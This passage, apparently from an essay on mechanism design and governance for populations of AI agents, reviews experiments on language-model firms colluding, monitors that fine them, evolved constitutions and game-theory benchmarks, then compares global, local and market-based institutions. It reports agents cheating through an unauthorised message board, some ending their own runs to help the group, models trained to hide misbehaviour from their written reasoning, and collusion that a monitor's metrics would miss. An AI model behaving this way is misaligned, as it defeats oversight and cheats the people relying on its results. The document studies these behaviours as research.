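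The network learned a policy close to the third one, except that it withheld returns from players who contributed a small fraction of their coins. This gave people a reason to contribute at least half.

Training the network on people directly would have taken too long, so the researchers recorded people playing under simpler policies, trained other networks to imitate how those people played and voted, and searched for the policy that won the most simulated votes. Then they tested it on new players, who played one game under each of two policies and voted for the one they preferred. The learned policy won more votes than a range of policies the researchers had devised. It also beat the choices of human participants who took the network's place.

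This is good evidence that a policy trained on simulated people can appeal to real ones. But a majority vote favours whatever suits the three poorer players. In the table, they would choose the third policy over the second, although the group earns 44 coins under both. Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a "tyranny of the majority". The experiment also lacked selection. Players learned through repeated play in their own games, but successful ways of exploiting the policy could not spread to later groups.

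Designing a good policy requires a model of how people respond to it, but the available data come from people responding to other policies. One later project addressed this by starting with a random policy, collecting players' votes, using them to train a better policy, and repeating the process with new players. After about seven cycles, the resulting policy was more popular than strong policies that people had designed. Another project trained its policy on simulated players who had time to adapt before each change, and that policy also encouraged new human players to contribute.

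Imitating past behaviour remains risky where a population can jump between equilibria. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of telephones, which spread suddenly once enough people had one. In the two-standards game, data collected while A is below one third would show only A declining, so a network trained on that data would have no example of A spreading. These methods also don't guarantee protection against strategic players. Somebody could train a program to disrupt the policy, and people who know their choices are training data could try to influence the result.

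If AI agents will join the population, a test on people alone may give misleading results. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which a few bots that acted partly at random helped people coordinate, and another in which a few players who always cooperated stabilised cooperation among the rest.

### Fines in a market run by AI agents

AI agents can learn to collude without being told to. In a 2024 experiment, language models ran two firms that sold the same two products, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply than the other firm could. In all ten runs reported for this setting, the firms soon divided the market, each concentrating on the product it could make more cheaply. Under the experiment's costs and demand, each firm earns about 1,444 a round if they compete. If each sells only the product it makes more cheaply, and sets output to maximise profit, it earns 1,800, and customers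 pay 70 instead of 63.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that checks on single agents miss this kind of harm, because each agent may be doing just what its operator asked. They propose monitoring groups of agents and changing their incentives. In a companion paper with the same short title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in the two-product market, with three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

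Some pairs had no rules against collusion, and others had a written ban in their instructions. In a third condition, a program monitored the firms' output and market shares. It first warned a firm that seemed to be colluding, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and could suspend it from the market. Firms that returned to competing could recover good standing. Each condition had 90 runs.

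| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Monitoring and fines reduced collusion in all six pairings. The effect of the written ban depended on the model. With the ban, the Grok pair's score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but the GPT-5 Mini pair's score rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

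The fines follow a simple rule. A penalty deters collusion if

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*,

where *p* is the probability of incurring it, *S* is its size and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. Dividing the market adds about 356 a round to a firm's profit, and the lowest fine would take 630 of its 1,800. A firm must therefore expect to pay that fine in at least 56 per cent of rounds, or the highest fine in at least 20 per cent.

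The result is less conclusive than it looks, because the collusion score uses the same measures as the monitor: how much each firm specialises and how concentrated each product's market is. If both firms instead cut all their outputs by a tenth from the competitive level, each would earn about 7 per cent more at customers' expense. Specialisation and market shares would stay the same, so the score would be zero. Total profit did fall by 16 per cent under monitoring, but the fines may account for part of that. A better test would also compare the prices customers paid.

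Measures that the mechanism does not reward can also reveal problems that the rewarded measures miss. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026), organisations of AI agents improved their business scores in 12 simulated consulting and software tasks while falling behind on ethics.

The agents in the market kept notes from round to round, so they could learn, but no strategy spread by copying or reproduction. In every round, they received notices of what the program was monitoring. The experiment therefore shows how agents respond to visible enforcement, but not how they act when they believe nobody is watching.

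### Evolving the rules instead of the agents

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, did use selection, but it acted on written rules. Their simulated society contains six agents, all running the same language model, in two teams that gather materials for building projects. Agents can also talk, share, steal and attack. Every ten turns, the simulation removes the agent that has contributed least, so an agent can survive by harming a rival as well as by working. After 40 turns the society's score is

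*S* = 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*,

or zero if this is negative. *P* is the completed share of the projects, *V* is the share of agents that survive, and *C* measures conflict. The simulation always removes four of the six agents, so the score cannot exceed 0.6.

A list of rules, called a constitution, guided all the agents. In each of 30 iterations, a language model rewrote existing constitutions, and those that scored well were more likely to be used as parents for the next ones. Three populations of constitutions evolved separately, except that they exchanged their best members every five iterations.

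A constitution with instructions to sabotage and hoard scored 0. One with instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a single attempt scored 0.332. The best evolved constitution, whose first rule was to deposit needed materials immediately, scored 0.556. Communication and sharing made up less than 1 per cent of agents' actions under this constitution, compared with 62 per cent under the helpful, harmless and honest one.

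The search started from the sabotage constitution and removed conflict in its first iteration, so it could escape at least one bad starting point. But one of three runs with a single population got stuck at 0.255, with agents spending most of their actions on messages.

The evolved rules mainly improved efficiency. Agents told to be helpful, harmless and honest also avoided all conflict, and just as many survived. The evolved rules scored higher only because agents completed more of the projects, reportedly 91 per cent instead of 30. The 91 per cent figure does not fit the published rules. Six agents with one action per turn, and a removal every ten turns, have 180 actions in total, but the projects need 300 units of material and an agent gathers one unit at a time. The simulation must have differed from its description, so the ranking of the constitutions is more informative than the scores.

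Kumar and colleagues tested only one agent model and did not check whether the agents recognised the simulation as a test. They also list a fixed random seed, so the final test may have used the same map on which the rules evolved. A designer should try evolved rules on new maps and other models before concluding that they work generally.

### Different models and different wording

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested many more situations, but each required only one decision. Its 1,535 short scenarios, generated from a database of AI risks, are two-player games, such as two states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. The same model chose for both sides, and there was no selection.

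Across 15 models, 61 per cent of outcomes were the best available for the two sides together. In the prisoner's dilemma the average was 47 per cent, but Claude 4.5 Opus achieved 98 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. When a mechanism seems to produce cooperation, the result may therefore be due to the model used in the test.

The models' choices also depended on how the scenarios were worded. Adding numerical payoffs lowered the share of socially best outcomes by about 11 percentage points on average. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemma and left only the payoffs, the models defected, which is the equilibrium strategy, about 91 per cent of the time. In games where both sides had to choose the same option, shuffling the order of the options lowered the success rate by another 10.5 points compared with numerical payoffs alone.

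Cobben and colleagues then described five mechanisms to six of the models: messages, binding contracts, penalties, side payments and a mediator who privately recommends an action to each side. The mediator raised the share of socially best outcomes by 31 points, but contracts raised it by only 3.

Two of the mechanisms did harm in Chicken, a version of the hawk-dove game in which two drivers head towards each other and crash unless at least one swerves. Contracts raised the crash rate from 6 to 38 per cent, and messages raised it to 26 per cent. The models often went straight after learning that the other driver would swerve. In a stag hunt, learning that the other player will cooperate should help, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best by hunting stag too. A designer who is unsure which game the agents are playing should test the mechanism in both.

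These tests measure how models respond to a description of a mechanism. The models read that a contract or mediator existed, but no institution enforced anything, so the tests provide little evidence about whether real enforcement would work.

Cobben and colleagues also checked whether models had recognised the test and changed their behaviour to pass it. A language model read the written reasoning of ten models and found signs of this in only 0.34 per cent of samples. This is reassuring, but a model could recognise a test without writing that it had. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues mentioned earlier, training taught models not to reveal their misbehaviour in their written reasoning.

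Tests of AI agents also go out of date quickly. Providers withdrew two of the 15 models before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their runs. A designer who relies on such a test should repeat it whenever the agents' model changes.

### Agents that give up their own success

Most of the incentives discussed so far assume that an agent cares about its own payoff. An incident in July 2026, during the OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation described earlier, suggests that this assumption can fail. The agents each had their own task, but they used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found in the agents' records, including that some agents deliberately ended their own runs to obtain information for the group.

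i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. Training may have made the agents so agreeable that others could talk them into it. They may have picked up the habit of self-sacrifice from human writing. Or developers may have rewarded groups of agents for shared success. Rubin stresses that these are hypotheses.

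*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, develops the third explanation. Suppose that five agents work on separate tasks, and training rewards each of them for the total number of successes. One agent has a 20 per cent chance of success, but if it gives up, each of the other four becomes 10 percentage points more likely to succeed. The group loses 0.2 expected successes and gains 0.4, so training would reinforce giving up, whereas training on individual success would discourage it. Agents trained on the shared reward might then keep the habit in a setting where they no longer share rewards.

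OpenAI has confirmed that it trains agents to work together and believes this training led to some unauthorised collaboration. It has not confirmed that it rewarded groups in this way. One reader of the post suggests that the agents may simply have learned to follow instructions from a coordinating agent. The evidence is mixed. Some sacrifices followed direct requests, but one agent that still had a chance of success weighed the group's benefit against its own risk and backed out. Other agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have had little to lose. An experiment could separate these explanations by independently varying an agent's own stake and the pressure from other agents.

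The incident lasted days and involved no selection across generations, although the training before it may have selected for cooperation. A designer needs to know whether a penalty on one agent still deters it when the benefit goes to the others, and cannot learn this by testing agents in isolation.

The mix of models in a test may also matter. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how far five models appeared to consider one another's welfare in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models of their own family than for others. Cobben and colleagues likewise found that socially best outcomes were 6 points less common when different models played each other. In the market experiment, however, mixed pairs colluded about as much as same-model pairs, so a designer cannot rely on variety to prevent collusion.

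### Finding strategies that spread slowly

None of these experiments had the agents' own strategies compete and reproduce over many generations. Han and colleagues list the link between short experiments and long-run evolution as an open question. A strategy can be too rare to notice during a test and still take over later. If a way of exploiting a rule leaves 5 per cent more copies per generation than the alternatives, it needs about 94 generations to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half.

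A designer who can think of such a strategy can test it right away by taking a population that follows the rules, adding a few agents that use the strategy, and measuring whether those agents earn more than the others. This shows whether the strategy would start to spread, but not where the population would end up.

To find strategies that nobody has thought of, the designer can let them evolve against a fixed mechanism. Kumar and colleagues had a language model rewrite a constitution shared by the agents, and a search like theirs takes about 180 simulations and costs 50 to 100 dollars. The model could instead rewrite each agent's private instructions and keep those that earned the most. The results would depend on how well the simulation matched real use, but the designer could discover some exploits before anyone profited from them.

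### A checklist

The subsidy for standard A and the market fines illustrate five checks that a designer should make before relying on a mechanism.

1. Start from bad states. If 40 per cent of the population already uses A, a trial will succeed with any subsidy or none, because A spreads unaided above one third. The trial should start with A at 1 per cent and include a comparison group that receives no subsidy.
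2. Add mutants that exploit the rule. Some users of B could falsely claim to use A. While A is rare, they would earn B's higher payoff as well as the subsidy and so outgrow the honest users. If the designer counted them as users of A, the subsidy would also end before A's true share reached one third.
3. Misstate the payoffs. Suppose that two users of B earn 1.2 each instead of 1, but the designer does not know this. Under the earlier feedback subsidy, a surplus of 0.1 is then too small for A to spread from a low share. A surplus of 0.5 is large enough, but a designer who stops paying at one third stops too soon, because the threshold has risen to 37.5 per cent.
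4. Delay the information. If the monitor takes six rounds to notice that two firms have divided the market, each firm has already gained about 2,130, which is more than the largest single fine of 1,800. The designer should find the longest delay at which the mechanism still works.
5. Withdraw the incentive and keep watching. In the market experiment, monitoring continued throughout each run, so nobody knows whether the firms would have divided the market again without it. If behaviour reverts, the designer needs a permanent source of funding and enforcement.

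## Who should run the mechanism

Most of the models so far assume a designer who can measure behaviour, impose payments and be trusted to want a good outcome. A city government may come close to this when it charges drivers to use its roads. No existing body has comparable powers over the whole world, and the proposed substitutes range from a single supreme authority to markets that nobody controls.

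### A single authority

Bostrom thought that controlling evolution might require a global authority, which he calls a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency would be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of the world. It could be a democracy or a dictatorship, and it could leave most decisions to people below it.

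The argument for a singleton is that an authority covering only part of the world would be outgrown by the rest. In the earlier example, one group grows by 3 per cent a year and the other, which spends some of its income on enjoyment, grows by 2 per cent. An authority could keep the two equal by transferring enough from the first to the second that both grew by 2.5 per cent. But a country that did this alone would face rivals growing at 3 per cent. If it started with half of the world's wealth, it would have only 8 per cent after 500 years. The authority therefore has to cover everybody and be strong enough to stop anyone from leaving.

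That strength could also make a bad future permanent, because an agency that can defeat every threat to its supremacy can also defeat reformers. Suppose that bad rulers have a 1 per cent chance of taking control in any decade. If people can remove them after ten years on average, the world is badly governed about 1 per cent of the time. If nobody can remove them, they have about a 40 per cent chance of taking permanent control within 500 years, and permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe.

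Rönn discusses an extreme version that Bostrom described to provoke debate, the "High-Tech Panopticon". Everybody would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and officers would check any suspicious behaviour. Rönn fears that a world government created solely to prevent existential risks would end up like this. He also points out that the United Nations cannot police its strongest members, and that states rarely give up power voluntarily, so most empires have grown through war. Trying to create a singleton could therefore be dangerous even if the result would be good.

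### Many local bodies

*A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) compares one global enforcer with many local ones. In its version of the collective-risk dilemma, 100 players meet in random groups of four. At least three members must contribute a tenth of their wealth, or the group risks losing everything. Players can free ride, contribute, or contribute and pay another 3 per cent of their wealth to support an institution that fines free riders 30 per cent.

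A global institution needs the support of 25 of the 100 players and then fines free riders in every group. A local institution needs one supporter in a group of four and acts only within that group. Both require 25 per cent support, but their results differ greatly when the risk is low.

| Risk of losing everything | Groups that succeed under a global body | Groups that succeed under local bodies |
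|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 50% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

At a risk of 20 per cent, contributing is never worthwhile without fines. A player's contribution is decisive at most 45 per cent of the time, so its expected benefit is at most 9 per cent of the player's wealth, while it costs 10 per cent. Once a global body has 25 supporters, its fines make free riding less profitable than contributing, and nearly everyone contributes. Supporters are then paying for enforcement that is hardly needed, so players start to copy contributors who do not pay for it. When support drops below 25, the fines stop everywhere at once and free riding returns.

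Local enforcement does not depend on one threshold for the whole population. With only ten supporters, there is no global body, but about 35 per cent of groups contain a supporter and so have a working institution. With 25 supporters, a global body protects every group, while local bodies protect only 69 per cent. Local bodies still do better in the model because they are easier to start and keep going. A global body with secure funding, such as a compulsory levy, would avoid the collapse that occurs in the model.

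As in Santos and Pacheco's model, each group faces its own disaster. This matters more for an engineered pathogen or a self-replicating AI, which could spread from anywhere, than for carbon emissions, where one region can make up for another's shortfall. The 100 players form 25 groups. If a failure in any group destroyed all 25, a success rate of 97.6 per cent per group would give the population only a 54 per cent chance of survival, assuming that groups fail independently.

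Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest building small agreements first and linking or enlarging them later. Their example is the Western Climate Initiative, which began with a few US states and later took in Canadian and Mexican members. Research on real shared resources also favours combining local and higher-level management. Berkes, in *Cross-Scale Institutional Linkages*, concludes that neither works well alone.

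### Ostrom's rules for shared resources

Much of that research follows the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had managed shared resources successfully for a long time. She identified eight principles behind their institutions. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) adapts these principles to organisations that use AI agents.

| Ostrom's principle | Harré's version for AI |
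|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Define what people decide and what AI decides |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Adapt systems to local knowledge and practice |
| Users help to make the rules | Give people whom AI affects a say in its design |
| Accountable monitoring | Let people see how AI behaves and what it causes |
| Graduated sanctions | Start with mild correction and end with shutdown |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Let people challenge and override decisions quickly |
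| Outside authorities respect self-government | Support local governance through law |
| Nested layers | Link oversight of one workplace to industry standards |

Harré illustrates graduated sanctions with a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always saves a player one year in jail. The institution counts each player's defections and adds *λk* years to the sentence of a player with *k* defections on record. If *λ* is 0.4, a player with three defections faces an extra 1.2 years, which is more than the year saved by defecting. This leniency towards early mistakes is sensible for overfishing, but not for an act that could cause a catastrophe the first time. To prevent such an act, graduated sanctions would have to apply to earlier and smaller offences, such as skipping a safety test.

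Harré's cases range from local to global. In one local case, lobster fishers in Maine defend their harbour's territory by first warning intruders, then interfering with their traps, then destroying their gear and finally excluding them. It helps that lobsters stay in one area and that the fishers know one another. These conditions may not hold for AI systems, because copies can cross borders in seconds and their operators may not know one another.

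The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) has coordinated internet addresses since 1998. Governments, companies, technical experts and civil society all take part, and the community can remove board members. ICANN kept working after the US government gave up oversight in 2016. Its task is easier than controlling dangerous technology because an address is useful only if everybody's computer connects it to the same site. Members therefore have a reason to follow the common system, as users do once everyone has adopted standard A, whereas a developer may gain by breaking a safety rule.

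### Making harm expensive through reputation

Rönn wants to make cooperation advantageous without a central enforcer. Participants in his "reputational market" would choose the outcomes they value and ways to measure them. Forecasters would then bet on how much each company will affect those outcomes, for example how many deaths it will cause or how likely its AI is to enable a terrorist attack. The market would combine the forecasts, weighted by the participants' values, into a score for each company.

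A poor score becomes costly because doing business with a low scorer lowers a company's own score. Suppose a chip maker would earn $10 million a year by supplying a reckless AI developer. If the damage to the chip maker's score leads investors to charge it an extra 0.1 percentage points on $20 billion of finance, it would pay $20 million more a year, so it is better off refusing the order.

In Rönn's example, the chip maker TSMC depends on machines from ASML, and ASML depends on investors such as pension funds. Pension funds in the OECD countries manage $51 trillion, and Rönn hopes that their duties to the public will make them care about the scores. The pressure would then pass down the supply chain to the AI developer. This could work for advanced chips, which few companies can make. It would do little about software that anybody can copy, or about products that a buyer could get from another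 supplier with no interest in its score.

The scores would also be open to manipulation. A developer whose chip supply depended on its score could afford to lose a lot of money betting on its own good behaviour to raise it. Traders who knew better would profit by betting against the developer, but only if they had enough money and the bets were settled soon. The developer could also hide the information needed to settle them. Rönn would penalise companies that withhold the facts participants consider most important, and use several measures of each value so that improving one was not enough.

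Existing environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies show how much can go wrong. Rönn reports an average correlation of only 0.54 between different providers' ratings of the same companies, compared with at least 0.94 for credit ratings. ESG ratings also often reward promises more than results. Forecasts of actual outcomes would be an improvement, but traders could not bet on extinction in the usual way, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. They would have to bet on warning signs instead, such as thefts of dangerous AI models.

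Rönn does not consider these markets a complete solution. He also supports regulation and technical measures, such as locks in computer chips that prevent people from training large uncertified models.

### Economies of AI agents

A designer could also build the market in which a population of AI agents interacts. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where AI agents trade. Such an economy may be created deliberately or by accident, and it may be more or less permeable, depending on how much events inside it can affect the human economy and vice versa.

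"Virtual Agent Economies" predicts that, without intervention, AI agents will form an economy that nobody designed and that is highly permeable, meaning closely connected to the human economy. It warns of a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading probably set off a sudden collapse in share prices. A separate currency for agents could slow the spread of such a crash to the human economy, but a completely sealed market would be useless. No single company can decide how permeable the agent economy is, and each may gain by connecting its own agents to real customers, so limiting permeability is a collective action problem.

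To share resources fairly, they propose auctions based on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user's agent would get the same amount of virtual money to bid for computing time, data and other resources. The result should pass an "envy test", meaning that nobody prefers another user's purchases and remaining money to their own. Suppose two users start with 100 credits each. The first values a block of computing time at 80 credits and a dataset at 20, while the second values them at 40 and 60. If the first buys the computing time for 40 and the second buys the dataset for 20, neither would want to swap.

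Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets do not make the agents equally good at bidding or at using what they buy. People without agents could be left out. Someone could also get extra budgets by inventing users, so some payments would require proof that an account belongs to a unique person.

Agents would carry tamper-evident credentials that record, for example, their successful transactions. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that broke the rules. Automated monitors would watch the market, a second automated layer would freeze suspicious transactions, and people would decide the hardest cases. The researchers recommend small trials first, such as letting agents manage a university's energy grid.

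A follow-up, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), considers the possibility that human-level general intelligence first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. It proposes four layers of defence: market design, safeguards on each agent, monitoring and regulation. If each layer independently stops 90 per cent of failures, one in 10,000 gets through. But if one flaw disables all four layers in 1 per cent of cases, at least one in 100 gets through. Using the same AI model for the agents, monitors and judges could create such a flaw.

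Two proposals from March 2026 deal more directly with the incentive to be safe. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) sorts agents into tiers by their weakest result on robustness tests, and includes a proof that overall safety does not fall as the economy grows. Someone still has to set the thresholds for each tier. The paper warns that powerful agents could influence a central administrator, and that coordinated agents could lower the thresholds if they were set by vote. Voting is especially risky if one company can create thousands of voters by copying a program.

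*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a separation of powers for agent economies. It also proposes premiums for agents with rigorous safety certification, so that certification is profitable and agents from less regulated economies do not drive certified agents out. The same competition can affect regulators.

### Regulators are under selection too

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model users, AI developers and regulators as three populations that each copy their more successful members. Users decide whether to adopt AI, developers whether to make it safe, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. Let *x* be the share of users who adopt and *y* the share of developers who are safe. A regulator that enforces the rules gains

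−*c* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*

compared with one that does not, where *c* is the cost of being able to enforce them and *v* is the cost of punishing an unsafe developer. This is always negative, because regulators receive the same funding either way. Enforcement therefore dies out, however severe the fines.

Governments could pay regulators a reward *R* for each unsafe developer they catch, which changes the expression to −*c* + *x*(1 − *y*)(*R* − *v*). If *c* and *v* are 0.5, *R* is 3 and all users adopt, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than 20 per cent of developers are unsafe. Regulators who succeed in making developers safe therefore lose their incentive to stay vigilant, as do the auditors in the model of Bova and colleagues.

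Alternatively, users could adopt AI only where the regulator has a good record. A lax regulator then loses the funding *b* that comes with adoption, which adds *bx* to the gain from enforcing the rules, where *x* is the share of users willing to adopt on this condition. If *b* is 2 and *x* is more than a quarter, the regulator does better by enforcing the rules even when every developer is safe. This is the better remedy in the model, but the only other option the model gives these users is not to adopt at all. Real users could also adopt without checking, which saves effort and keeps lax regulators funded.

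*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds journalists and other commentators, who can investigate both developers and regulators. They could supply the information users need, but they too must have a reason to investigate properly.

Developers can also choose their regulator by moving. Suppose strict and lax countries start with half the industry each, and firms in the lax ones grow 2 per cent faster a year. After 50 years the lax countries have 73 per cent of the industry, even if no existing firm has moved. A strict country can reduce this advantage by applying its rules to everything sold there, wherever the developer is based. Developers will comply if the market is worth more to them than the cost of complying, but the rule does not protect against a dangerous system that crosses the border without being sold.

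Harré is more hopeful about competition between rules. In his model, a set of rules spreads according to how well organisations perform under it, minus the cost of running it. Many jurisdictions can then try different rules and copy the best, and having many separate authorities makes it harder for anyone to capture them all. But this process favours rules that benefit the organisations using them. Suppose strict rules cost an organisation 1 and prevent harm of 5, of which only 0.5 would have fallen on that organisation. The rules have a net benefit of 4, but they become less common because the organisation is 0.5 worse off.

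### Comparing the candidates

| Who runs it | Information | Enforcement | Risk of capture | Legitimacy | Reversing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World authority | Far from local facts | Strong everywhere | One very valuable target | Depends on everyone having a say | Very hard if it can suppress opposition |
| Local bodies | Close to local facts | Weak across borders | Many targets, but pressure to be lax | Strong among members | Possible one place at a time |
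| Reputation market | Combines many forecasts | Needs few suppliers and concerned investors | Rich firms can bet on themselves | Participants choose the values | Scores can change quickly |
| Walled agent economy | Records every transaction | Strong inside the wall | Operators or groups of agents | Weak for people without agents | Easier while the wall holds |

The most important difference between risks is whether one failure can harm everyone. If it can, some rule has to apply worldwide, because local bodies and reputation markets leave too many gaps. That rule can still be narrow. For example, an international body could inspect large data centres and ban the release of self-replicating AI without controlling taxes, speech or most research. The complete central control of AI reproduction that Müller and colleagues recommend would reach much further and carry more of the dangers of a singleton.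 For risks that stay local, many separate bodies are better because they can learn from one another's mistakes.

Even a narrow body could expand its powers. To limit this risk, its members could let its mandate expire unless they regularly renewed it, and keep its inspectors separate from those who set the rules. But an expiry date would let states that want laxer rules end the controls by refusing to renew them, and in Lo and Zhao's model, selection then takes over again. Keeping a ban in force for, say, two years after the mandate ended would reduce this danger by giving the remaining members time to agree on a replacement.
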